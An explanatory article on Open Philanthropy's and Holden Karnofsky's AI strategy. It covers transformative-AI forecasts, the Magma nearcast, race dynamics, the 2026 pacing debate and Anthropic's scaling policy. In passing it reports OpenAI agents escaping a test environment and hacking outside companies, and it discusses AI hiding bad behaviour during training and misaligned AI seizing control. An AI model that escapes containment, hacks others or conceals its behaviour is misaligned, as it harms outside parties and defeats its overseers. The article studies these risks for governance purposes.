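# Open Philanthropy's strategy for AI governance and Holden Karnofsky's strategy writings

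## The case that advanced AI makes this the most important century

Open Philanthropy is an American funder that makes grants mostly on behalf of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It began funding work on AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested, as Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a 2025 account of its strategy.

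Much of the thinking behind this work comes from Holden Karnofsky. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, and Open Philanthropy grew out of it. He was Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive in 2021, when he published the essay series "The Most Important Century" on his blog, Cold Takes. He took leave in 2023 to work on AI safety and moved in 2024 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, an AI developer whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. He works mainly on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to Spencer Greenberg's podcast episode *The most important century with Holden Karnofsky*.

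In the 2021 series, Karnofsky claims that this century could matter more than any other in human history, because during this century AI may determine who or what runs the world for a very long time afterwards.

### Transformative AI and PASTA

Open Philanthropy wanted a term for AI that would matter on this scale whether or not it resembled a human mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave three examples of what would probably qualify:

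- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to cause such a transition.
- AI that could do, at about the cost of a human worker, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- AI-based surveillance, weapons or similar technology advanced enough to drive such a transition directly.

The 2021 series concentrates on scientific work. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky uses the name PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement") for AI that can do essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology. PASTA need not be good at everything, as long as it removes the need for people at each step of research.

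### The argument step by step

The argument begins with the chance that someone builds PASTA before 2100, which Karnofsky put at about two in three.

For most of history, more people produced more ideas, which raised output, which fed more people, so economic growth accelerated. That loop weakened once greater wealth stopped leading to more children. AI that can do research would restore it, because extra output would buy more computers to run more copies of the AI. Growth could then rise from a few percent a year to 100% or more.

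The series then considers what such a burst of progress might produce, including "digital people", minds that run on computers. Cold Takes' *Most Important Century*, the collected edition of the essays, links digital people to unprecedented productivity and control of the environment, and then to a stable civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. The early years matter because whoever sets up a civilisation with such complete control of its surroundings can also fix its values, and later generations may have no way to change them.

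A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its designers did not intend, could end up in charge instead of humans, and its values would then be the ones that last.

Karnofsky also gave at least a 50% chance that, if PASTA arrives, humans as we know them soon cease to be the main force in world events. If that happens, he gave at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build the stable galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying these figures by his probability that PASTA arrives gives about one in three for the loss of humanity's central place and one in six for the whole chain, close to the 15–30% he states for this being the most important century "in one sense or another". The two 50% figures are judgements, without the detailed forecasting models that support the arrival date. Halving both lowers the probability of the whole chain to about 4%.

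Karnofsky took seriously the objection that the claim is too wild to believe. Humans have existed for at least 500 centuries, and only one can be the most important, so a naive starting probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. He replied that if a civilisation is going to spread through the galaxy, it will probably start within the next 100,000 years, which gives each of those 1,000 centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. By his reckoning, that is still about 100 times lower than his estimate, so evidence that this century is unusual has to make up the difference.

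### What the growth calculation shows

Some of that evidence comes from economic history. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, starts from an economy that grows 2% a year and so doubles about every 35 years. Over 8,200 years it would grow by a factor of

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70.

He estimated the number of atoms available by taking the highest published mass for the Milky Way and assuming that all of it is hydrogen, the lightest element. This gives an overestimate of about 5.4 × 10^69 atoms. Nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in that time without going faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

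Some readers objected that creativity can raise the quality of life without using more material. Karnofsky responds in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He thinks such an economy would require a transformation far beyond any in history so far, though he does not call it unimaginable. Even a critical reply, *This Can Go On, pt. 1*, accepts that 2% growth is too fast to sustain for 8,200 years and explores a gentler "simmer scenario".

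So present growth cannot last, but this does not mean that AI will end it or that it will end soon. Growth of 2% a year could continue through this century and the next fifty without reaching the limit. The calculation is equally compatible with stagnation, collapse, or an explosion in which the economy doubles every year and reaches the same limit in about 250 years. When readers objected that the limit would not matter for a few thousand years, Karnofsky replied in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to view history as an observer billions of years old would, for whom today's growth has only just begun. This perspective helps show how unusual the present is, but not when present growth will end.

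To give a date, Karnofsky needed the claim that economic growth will speed up again. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a curve to the whole of economic history and extrapolated it to explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Other researchers dispute the shape of the curve, and growth in the richest countries has been steady or slowing for generations. Karnofsky conceded that this steadiness made him sceptical of transformative AI by 2036 in particular.

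### The forecasts and how they have fared

In May 2016 Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He distrusted the available expert surveys because he thought the answers were mostly off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with three AI researchers who were also his friends, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Karnofsky acknowledged that the three were not a representative sample.

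In 2021 Karnofsky estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. By February 2023 he estimated at least a 10% chance within ten years, which moved his earliest date from 2036 to 2033.

The 2021 figures drew on two Open Philanthropy models. One, by Tom Davidson, relies almost entirely on how long people have tried to build advanced AI and how much effort they have put in. It extends an old rule that after n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(n + 2). Applied crudely to the 65 years from 1956 to 2021, the rule gives about 18.5% for the following 15 years. Davidson's more careful version gives 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Those figures are lower than Karnofsky's, but close enough that evidence about AI itself could plausibly explain the difference.

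The other model, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, supplied that evidence. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using biological reference points such as the computing power of a human brain or all the computation done by animal brains throughout evolution. She then projected how fast the computation available to AI developers would grow, counting better algorithms as extra computation. In her projection, developers would have enough computation to train such a system in the 2050s.

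That date now looks too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander traces most of the error to one input. Cotra had assumed, based largely on a study of image classifiers, that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the real figure was nearer 200%. Effective computation grew about 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold she expected. At the actual rate, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in under 12 years instead of about 22. John Crox put the corrected growth figures into a later version of the model and got 2030. Alexander is not neutral, since he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. But Cotra herself had said that algorithmic progress was the input she had studied least.

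Most forecasters have since moved in the same direction. Berger and Oehlsen write that the 2016 forecast felt very bold when Open Philanthropy made it, and that some of the organisation's early views now look accurate or even conservative. Alexander wrote that current opinion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts for fully automated coding earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

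None of this proves Karnofsky right. No outcome in 2036 could refute a forecast of "at least 10%", and PASTA does not exist in late 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research and that expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. But Karnofsky's view has held up better than that of the critics who thought it absurd even to discuss PASTA arriving within a few decades.

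### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to have profound effects but reject the idea that those effects will come suddenly.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, individuals and firms adopting those products, and whole organisations and legal systems adapting to them. Different constraints limit the speed of each stage. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until they redesigned their buildings and working practices around them. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because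 developers could not safely let them learn from crashes. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If change takes decades, regulators, employers and courts have time to notice problems and respond.

This view is compatible with fast progress in the laboratory. In September 2025, the authors stressed in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because AI benefits or harms people only once someone puts it to use. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and each generation builds a better one, could count against the view. The authors doubted that even this would overcome the outside limits, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. Narayanan (2026) made the condition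 explicit in *What will be left for us to work on?*, writing that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some such discontinuity.

Narayanan agrees that AI is transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, so by the 2016 definition he and Karnofsky both expect transformative AI. They disagree about whether AI that does research can change the world before it is fully adopted.

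The argument from slow adoption is also weaker for deliberate harm than for jobs and growth, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* For misuse, they argue instead that defenders can keep up if governments invest in resilience, for example through better screening of DNA orders and security testing for hospitals. They admit that governments have so far done little of this.

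### What would tell the two views apart

Economic statistics can't yet show whether AI is a normal technology. In mid-2026, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, which fits both the normal-technology view and the opposing one. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two camps agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong artificial general intelligence exists, so the economy could look unremarkable until shortly before explosive growth.

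Better tests come from a conversation between Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and Narayanan. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, looked for observations that would change their minds. Together with predictions that Kapoor and Narayanan have made elsewhere, they give a fairly concrete list:

- If developers can train an AI mostly on games, code and simulations and it then copes with messy real tasks, such as interviewing a client and drafting a legal complaint, the supposed speed limit is weak. If every trade needs its own years of practice, the limit is real.
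- A general assistant that could book flights and send emails reliably, straight out of the box, by 2025 or 2026 would have been "a big shift" for Narayanan, because half a dozen separate barriers would have fallen within a year or two.
- Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Clear superhuman results in either would undercut their account of human ability.
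- AI agents that regularly produced original research good enough for expert reviewers would be direct evidence of something close to PASTA. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test as models improve.

Cotra's main worry is that AI companies will use their best systems mostly to speed up their own research, so that outsiders see modest products while the important change happens inside the companies. She asked Narayanan what he would think if internal records showed companies letting AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Outsiders do not normally see such records, and both favoured rules requiring companies to disclose more about how they use AI internally.

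## Should cautious developers keep building powerful AI?

Karnofsky distinguished two views of how to prepare for transformative AI, which may arrive this century. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that developers rush and release misaligned AI, so the priority is to coordinate and ease the pressure to compete. In the "competition" frame, the main concern is who gets powerful AI first, so the priority is to help the right company or country win. Helping a well-meaning company move faster looks useful in the competition frame but harmful in the caution frame, because rivals may speed up in response.

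Karnofsky thought people gave the competition frame too much weight. But he was not confident about which actions would help, and this made it hard to decide what to fund.

### Nearcasting

In 2022 he tried to make progress with what he called "nearcasting": answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world much like today's. He adapted the word from "nowcasting", in which forecasters estimate who would win an election if it took place today. He gave three reasons for the method:

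- It provides a starting point. Once strategists know what they would do if transformative AI were imminent, they can ask how the real future is likely to differ and adjust their answer.
- It concentrates on the futures in which preparation matters most. If transformative AI comes soon, the world will still resemble today's, and people will have little time to work out a response.
- It allows some learning. Strategists can repeat the exercise and see how their conclusions change as the world does.

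Karnofsky's main reservation about nearcasting was that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. Most of the best human knowledge came from observation and experiment, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in places with hindsight. He went ahead because he thought the evidence against such reasoning was thin, partly because earlier futurists had not used basic forecasting practices such as attaching probabilities to their predictions.

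### Magma's choice

Karnofsky's scenario follows a fictional AI company, Magma, whose name he borrowed from Ajeya Cotra. Magma trains its AI on human feedback, roughly by having people give a thumbs up or thumbs down to its work on a wide range of tasks. The company's leaders have good reason to think they can build something like PASTA within a year. They can also delay by 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor deploying a similar system first, either because Magma is well ahead or because its closest rivals are just as careful.

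If Magma goes ahead, its AI may be misaligned and take control from humans. Karnofsky called this "action risk". If Magma holds back, someone less careful may build equally dangerous AI. He called this "inaction risk".

He also imagined an International AI Agency (IAIA), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body backed by a treaty. It would track projects close to developing transformative AI and censure or shut down the dangerous ones. Karnofsky assumed that Magma and IAIA both meant well and trusted each other, which he acknowledged was a rosy assumption.

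Phase 1 lasts until Magma has transformative AI that is reliably aligned, so Magma's main task is alignment. It also needs enough security to stop outsiders from stealing its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and to contain its own AI if it proves dangerous. It can make deals with competitors, from sharing information to merging, or let them hold shares in Magma so that they gain from cooperating. It can also publish evidence about how dangerous AI is and how to make it safer. Meanwhile, IAIA monitors the major projects, endorses careful ones and presses careless ones to change. Magma and IAIA both have to be selective about what they share, because a finding that helps a careful developer may also help a careless one.

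Phase 2 begins when Magma has such a system but others could still release misaligned AI. Magma uses its AI to patch security holes, look for signs of misaligned AI at work and align still more capable systems. IAIA can require other developers to match the best known alignment methods, and can use AI to check that they comply. The hope is that safe systems stay ahead of dangerous ones in capability and resources. Karnofsky thought this could fail if alignment methods stopped working on more capable AI, if careless developers outspent careful ones, or if attack were so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems could cause a catastrophe despite many safe ones.

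By Phase 3, there is little risk that anyone will deploy misaligned AI. The main danger then is people, including governments that might use obedient AI to seize power.

Karnofsky allowed for drastic measures in the first two phases. If nothing else could stop dangerous deployments, IAIA might urge governments to suppress AI development around the world, using cyberattacks or the threat of military force if necessary. As a last resort, Magma might deploy AI that carried a real risk of catastrophe because others were about to deploy something worse. He wanted a high bar for that decision because anyone in Magma's position would be inclined to think the world would be better off if they acted first.

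The scenario depends heavily on Magma having 6 to 24 months. Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann, who reviewed Karnofsky's work on the scenario, suggested that this range might be unlikely, because developers might either cooperate and have more than two years, or compete, spy on one another and have less than six months.

### Racing through a minefield

In December 2022 Karnofsky restated the problem as a race through a minefield, in which a single mine could endanger every developer. He divided companies and governments into the cautious and the incautious, and argued that the cautious ones together must always be able to stop the incautious ones from deploying misaligned AI, or stop that AI from causing a catastrophe. This would probably require powerful AI, and if every cautious developer gave up building it, the incautious ones would end up with the stronger systems.

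He described six activities that would help cautious developers and governments succeed:

- Alignment work, to make AI less likely to pursue aims of its own.
- Threat assessment, which means measuring how dangerous AI systems are and demonstrating the danger to others.
- Avoiding races, for instance through agreements or mergers between companies that would each prefer to go slowly.
- Selective information sharing, so that safety methods spread widely while model weights and details of new capabilities do not.
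- Global monitoring, in which governments look for dangerous projects anywhere in the world and stop them.
- Defensive deployment, which means releasing AI only once it is safe, but then releasing it quickly so that it can help protect against AI from less careful developers.

Karnofsky argued that markets do not supply enough precautions because a company can profit from AI that is safe enough to sell but could still cause a catastrophe. Training might teach an AI to hide bad behaviour rather than give it up, and customers would not see the difference. Ordinary commercial security does not have to withstand a state's hackers, and competition does not lead companies to stop racing to build more powerful AI.

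Karnofsky thought the situation would be nerve-wracking even if alignment turned out to be fairly easy. If safe AI took only 10% more effort to build than dangerous AI, and many developers were racing, some might still skip the extra work.

### How a company would know when to stop

One reader objected that every AI company would think of itself as the careful one and feel justified in pushing ahead, and that none would know when to pause and turn to safety research. Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern. He replied that people who think about the risks constantly should in theory be able to judge when to pause, but that in practice there was a lot to do to make a pause more likely. In a later essay he admitted that, until AI is capable of catastrophe, a company can nearly always argue that it must move fast now to stay relevant and do good later. He saw no failsafe way for outsiders to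 decide which leaders to trust.

He gave a fuller answer in a July 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Speaking for himself, not Anthropic, he said that no particular level of capability would make him pause. If developers had a strong case that an AI was not trying to take over, he would see no good reason to stop. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop. Between these cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve. Announcing a pause might push governments to regulate and other companies to stop, or rivals might dismiss it and carry on.

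This is a reasonable test, but it doesn't fully answer the reader's objection. In unclear cases, a company's decision depends on its own prediction of how others would react to a pause, and it has a large financial interest in predicting that a pause would be useless.

### Lifland and Siegmann's estimates

Lifland and Siegmann accepted the scenario and estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Lifland put it at 25% and Siegmann at 56%. They expected that a few more months of thought could move Lifland's estimate to anywhere between 10% and 50%, and Siegmann's to anywhere between 42% and 78%. They guessed that Karnofsky's estimate was about 50%.

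Lifland got to 25% by adding up the chances of four routes to AI that shares human values well enough for people to hand over control to it. He gave 10% to theoretical insights nobody has foreseen, and 5% each to a mathematical theory of agents, to a patchwork of existing methods that happens to work, and to tools that locate an AI's goals and redirect them. Siegmann started from a 10% to 60% chance that AI would do what its developers intend without months of extra work, then added the chance that Magma could fix the problem if it did not. These are personal judgements about a favourable case, in which the leading company is careful and has at least six months to spare. Lifland said he might be more pessimistic without those conditions.

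They also doubted that extra effort would change much. They estimated the effect of doubling the work on AI risk by imagining that half of the talent disappeared, which they found easier. Lifland thought this would remove about 3% of the chance of success, and Siegmann 0.4%. If the chance of success is 25%, a 3% cut is less than one percentage point. Lifland thought the effect was small because the outcome depends mostly on how hard alignment is, which nobody controls. If he is right, a careful company gains only a little from doing more safety work than its rivals, and the case for it building powerful AI depends more on how it influences them.

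Lifland and Siegmann's main proposal was that leading companies should agree in advance to deploy whichever AI is best aligned, no matter who built it. Luck plays a large part in alignment, so the most careful company will not always produce the safest system. Suppose a careful company has a 10% chance of building well-aligned AI and its rival has a 4% chance. When the careful company tests its system, the results will probably be disappointing. Lifland and Siegmann estimated that in more than half of cases, the company would then put the chance that its system is well aligned below 4% and should prefer to let the rival try.

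The proposal takes the caution frame further than Karnofsky's scenario did, though it says he would probably not disagree. It acknowledges that companies would find it hard to give up the prestige of deploying first, and that an agreement might fail if it led several less careful developers to speed up.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Such an agreement also requires rivals who want one. Many people worried about AI describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer would rather everyone slowed down than raced, but whatever the others do, each does better by racing, so they all race. On this view, a company that joins the race makes the problem worse.

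In the 2025 interview Karnofsky "emphatically" rejected this description. He accepted that in a case like littering, people should act as they would want everyone who thinks like them to act. But he believed that too many AI developers did not want to slow down, because they did not believe in the risks or did not care about them, so their choices would not follow his. If Anthropic left, he argued, they would welcome the better odds of winning and hire the people who wanted to work at the frontier. Even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, he expected progress to slow only slightly. He compared the situation to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which nobody would call defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

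Karnofsky added that, unlike outsiders, a company at the frontier can make safety measures easy enough for competitors to copy, attract staff by behaving responsibly and so put pressure on others to do the same, and tell the public what the most capable models do. He acknowledged that his ties to Anthropic meant he was not neutral. He also said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development.

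The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the dilemma might have been real around 2019 to 2021, when a few worried leaders ran the main laboratories. Karnofsky partly agreed, but he doubted that even then a withdrawal would have slowed progress much, or that people would have used the extra time well. Wiblin also asked whether executives might be more worried in private than they admitted. Karnofsky said he would be embarrassed if everyone turned out to be secretly wishing to slow down, and very surprised if that were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China.

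### The 2026 calls to pace development

A year later, prominent people at the leading companies were publicly expressing something close to the view Karnofsky had doubted they held. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

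On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", a situation that resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

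The letter is weaker evidence than it first appears. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. They wanted the means to slow down, so someone who does not want to slow down now could sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces a count that puts the signatories at 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, or about 4% across the three companies, though a much larger share of the best-known names had signed. Musk's company xAI was absent.

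In September Amodei published an essay arguing for a slower pace. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, according to a December Axios report, *AI leaders beg*. Musk was one of the people Karnofsky had named, so Karnofsky's prediction looks wrong on this point.

But developers lose nothing by supporting a slowdown until it restricts them. No leading developer has agreed to a long delay that would hurt its own interests, and American policymakers still worry that slowing down would let China take the lead. Given the events of 2026, the prisoner's dilemma describes the leading American companies better than Karnofsky allowed. Those events provide little evidence about Chinese developers, who were a large part of his argument.

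His case for staying in the race does not depend entirely on this point. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company that slows down alone still falls behind. But if rivals would slow down together, negotiating with them becomes much more valuable, and a careful company has less excuse for racing without seeking an agreement.

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into proposed legislation that November. He argued that the risk of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, and is not fixed like a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He opposed a general pause but wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. These measures would give a national government much of the role that Karnofsky had imagined for IAIA. In 2022 Karnofsky had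 thought it too early to push for an actual regulator.

Amodei also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Magma could delay for 6 to 24 months, but only once, and only because no rival was close behind. Amodei's wait would bind every leading developer and could recur with each large advance, so three waits would add up to six to nine months. Even a short delay could be useful if developers used it well. Karnofsky argued in 2025 that a few months with roughly human-level AI could yield "millions of person-years" of work on safety and related problems, though this would require AI that people could trust to do the work.

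David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, opposed these calls from the start. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. He wanted product liability, not a system of official approval, to discipline developers, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

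His question about permission has a good answer. A company that slows down alone takes all the losses and may not make anyone safer, so its reluctance does not prove that it is bluffing. Competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, a problem Karnofsky raised in 2022. Liability also has a gap, because it works only when a court can trace the harm. Karnofsky warned in 2025 that a serious AI incident might go unrecognised because many business customers have their records of AI use deleted.

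Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Karpf wants stronger regulation but shares some of the suspicion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he questions whether the industry should police itself.

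The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Compulsory assessments and outside testing could favour large companies, which can afford them more easily than new competitors can. But the wait would probably hurt the company with the strongest model most, because it would have to wait first and its rivals could use the time to catch up.

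## What AI companies should commit to in advance

Amodei's plan depends on new legislation. Karnofsky's earlier Cold Takes post, *What AI companies can do today to help* (February 2023), covered what companies could do without new laws. At the time, he generally did not want companies to urge governments to pay more attention to AI.

Karnofsky's advice builds on four things he thought could reduce the risks: alignment research, strong security, standards and monitoring, and successful, careful AI projects. The fourth follows from his minefield argument that careful developers need powerful AI of their own.

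### The February 2023 advice

Karnofsky wanted companies to spend more on safety than the market rewards. He thought they should encourage their best researchers to work on alignment, and should find ways to collaborate with outside researchers. He wanted them to start on security early, because it could take years to build systems that can withstand a well-funded attempt to steal a model. He also wanted them to help write standards that define which abilities would make an AI system dangerous and what a company would do if it found them.

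Karnofsky also asked companies to avoid hype. He thought fewer flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers were generally better, because excitement draws in money and careless competitors. He feared that the easiest lesson to take from hype was that AI is powerful and that "people like me" should build it first, though some people argued that hype helps the public understand what is coming.

Karnofsky advised AI companies to set themselves up so that they could turn down profit. The leaders of an ordinary corporation have a legal duty to shareholders, who might sue if the company held back a dangerous but lucrative product. He suggested becoming a public benefit corporation, which gives directors more freedom, or putting a nonprofit in control. He also advised companies to warn employees and investors that they might hold back such a product, and to choose people likely to support that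 decision.

Karnofsky also wanted AI companies to rehearse hard decisions, such as when to stop training more powerful models and whom to tell if they thought they had built something dangerous. If a company's AI could do most of what people can do, the company would have to decide whether to use it for safety research or to build still stronger AI.

Companies still had to raise money, recruit and stay at the frontier, which Karnofsky compared to walking a tightrope. When a company presented a decision as good for humanity, he often asked whether a wish for commercial success could justify it just as well.

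Karnofsky suggested that companies state in advance how they would decide whether building more powerful models had become too dangerous. He thought such commitments should generally be non-binding, because nobody can predict the future in enough detail to write good binding ones. But he expected even a non-binding promise to make a company more likely to do the right thing when that was less profitable.

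### From a company's promise to a treaty

Karnofsky hoped that voluntary promises would lead to international rules in four steps:

1. Leading companies promise not to build or deploy a system unless they can convincingly show that it is safe. If they agree in advance that certain evidence is not good enough, they will find it harder to make excuses later.
2. Newer companies feel pressure to make similar promises, because refusing would put off potential employees and investors.
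3. Governments turn the same principles into regulations and enforceable treaties.
4. Governments look for dangerous projects at home and abroad, much as the United States watches for signs of nuclear weapons programmes, and press or force them to stop.

The first step is in some tension with his advice that commitments should be non-binding. A promise restrains a company only if breaking it has serious consequences, and he did not settle in the essay how serious they should be. That question later became the main point of dispute.

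In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to develop and promote such policies. Anthropic adopted the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks. Amodei describes one source of pressure on other companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it.

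California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. But Karnofsky acknowledged in 2026 that no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. There is no treaty either, though Amodei welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

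### How an if-then commitment works

Karnofsky continued this work at the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, writing about what he called if-then commitments. A company promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model shows a specific dangerous capability. The company does not have to slow down before the capability appears, and people who disagree about when it will appear can still agree on the response.

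Anthropic's commitment on chemical and biological weapons is the clearest example. The "if" is a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The "then" is a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers), tests for ways around them, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Under the original policy, Anthropic would have had to delay a model that crossed the threshold until the safeguards were ready.

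In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It had not shown that any model had crossed the threshold requiring them, but it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The commitment worked much as its designers had hoped, since the safeguards were feasible and the company could afford them.

### Karnofsky's case for version 3.0

Karnofsky began arguing for a new policy in February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic. Anthropic released the result, RSP version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. He led the work and explained his own reasons for it the same day.

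Karnofsky said the original policy was meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments might later require, and build agreement about the risks. Getting a careful company to pause while others carried on was never a main goal.

Karnofsky thought Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had worked best against jailbreaks, which trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Blocking jailbreaks required many departments to cooperate, including some with other priorities, and a public commitment gave those departments a shared target. He believed Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance to jailbreaks without something very like the RSP, but he was less sure that the result justified all the effort.

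The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal. But Karnofsky worried that this had drawn attention away from many duller security improvements. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 was supposed to stop a skilled employee with authorised access.

The main problem was the higher levels, which people generally understood to require protection against hackers backed by governments. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or accepting restrictions with much the same effect. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore badly damage the company, which created enormous pressure to decide that it had not. Karnofsky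 had felt this pressure, but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

He had also expected the evidence to be clearer. He used the term "grey zone" for cases where a company can neither show that a risk is low nor convince others that it is high. In biology, for example, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and an extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Stronger models are available before such studies finish.

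Karnofsky argued that a company that paused alone in the grey zone would probably look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He could imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but he did not trust himself to define them in advance. He preferred ambitious but achievable goals, which he compared to trying to beat your own best time in a race instead of the world record.

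### What changed in the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. It now lists security against a powerful state's hackers as a recommendation for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to" following alone.

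Two kinds of document replace much of the old system. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals. Anthropic can change these goals, but says it will try not to weaken them just because it has missed them. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it is going ahead.

Anthropic has kept some of its promises to delay. They concern highly capable models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all the competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. These conditions are narrow, and Anthropic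 decides whether they apply.

### The case against the change

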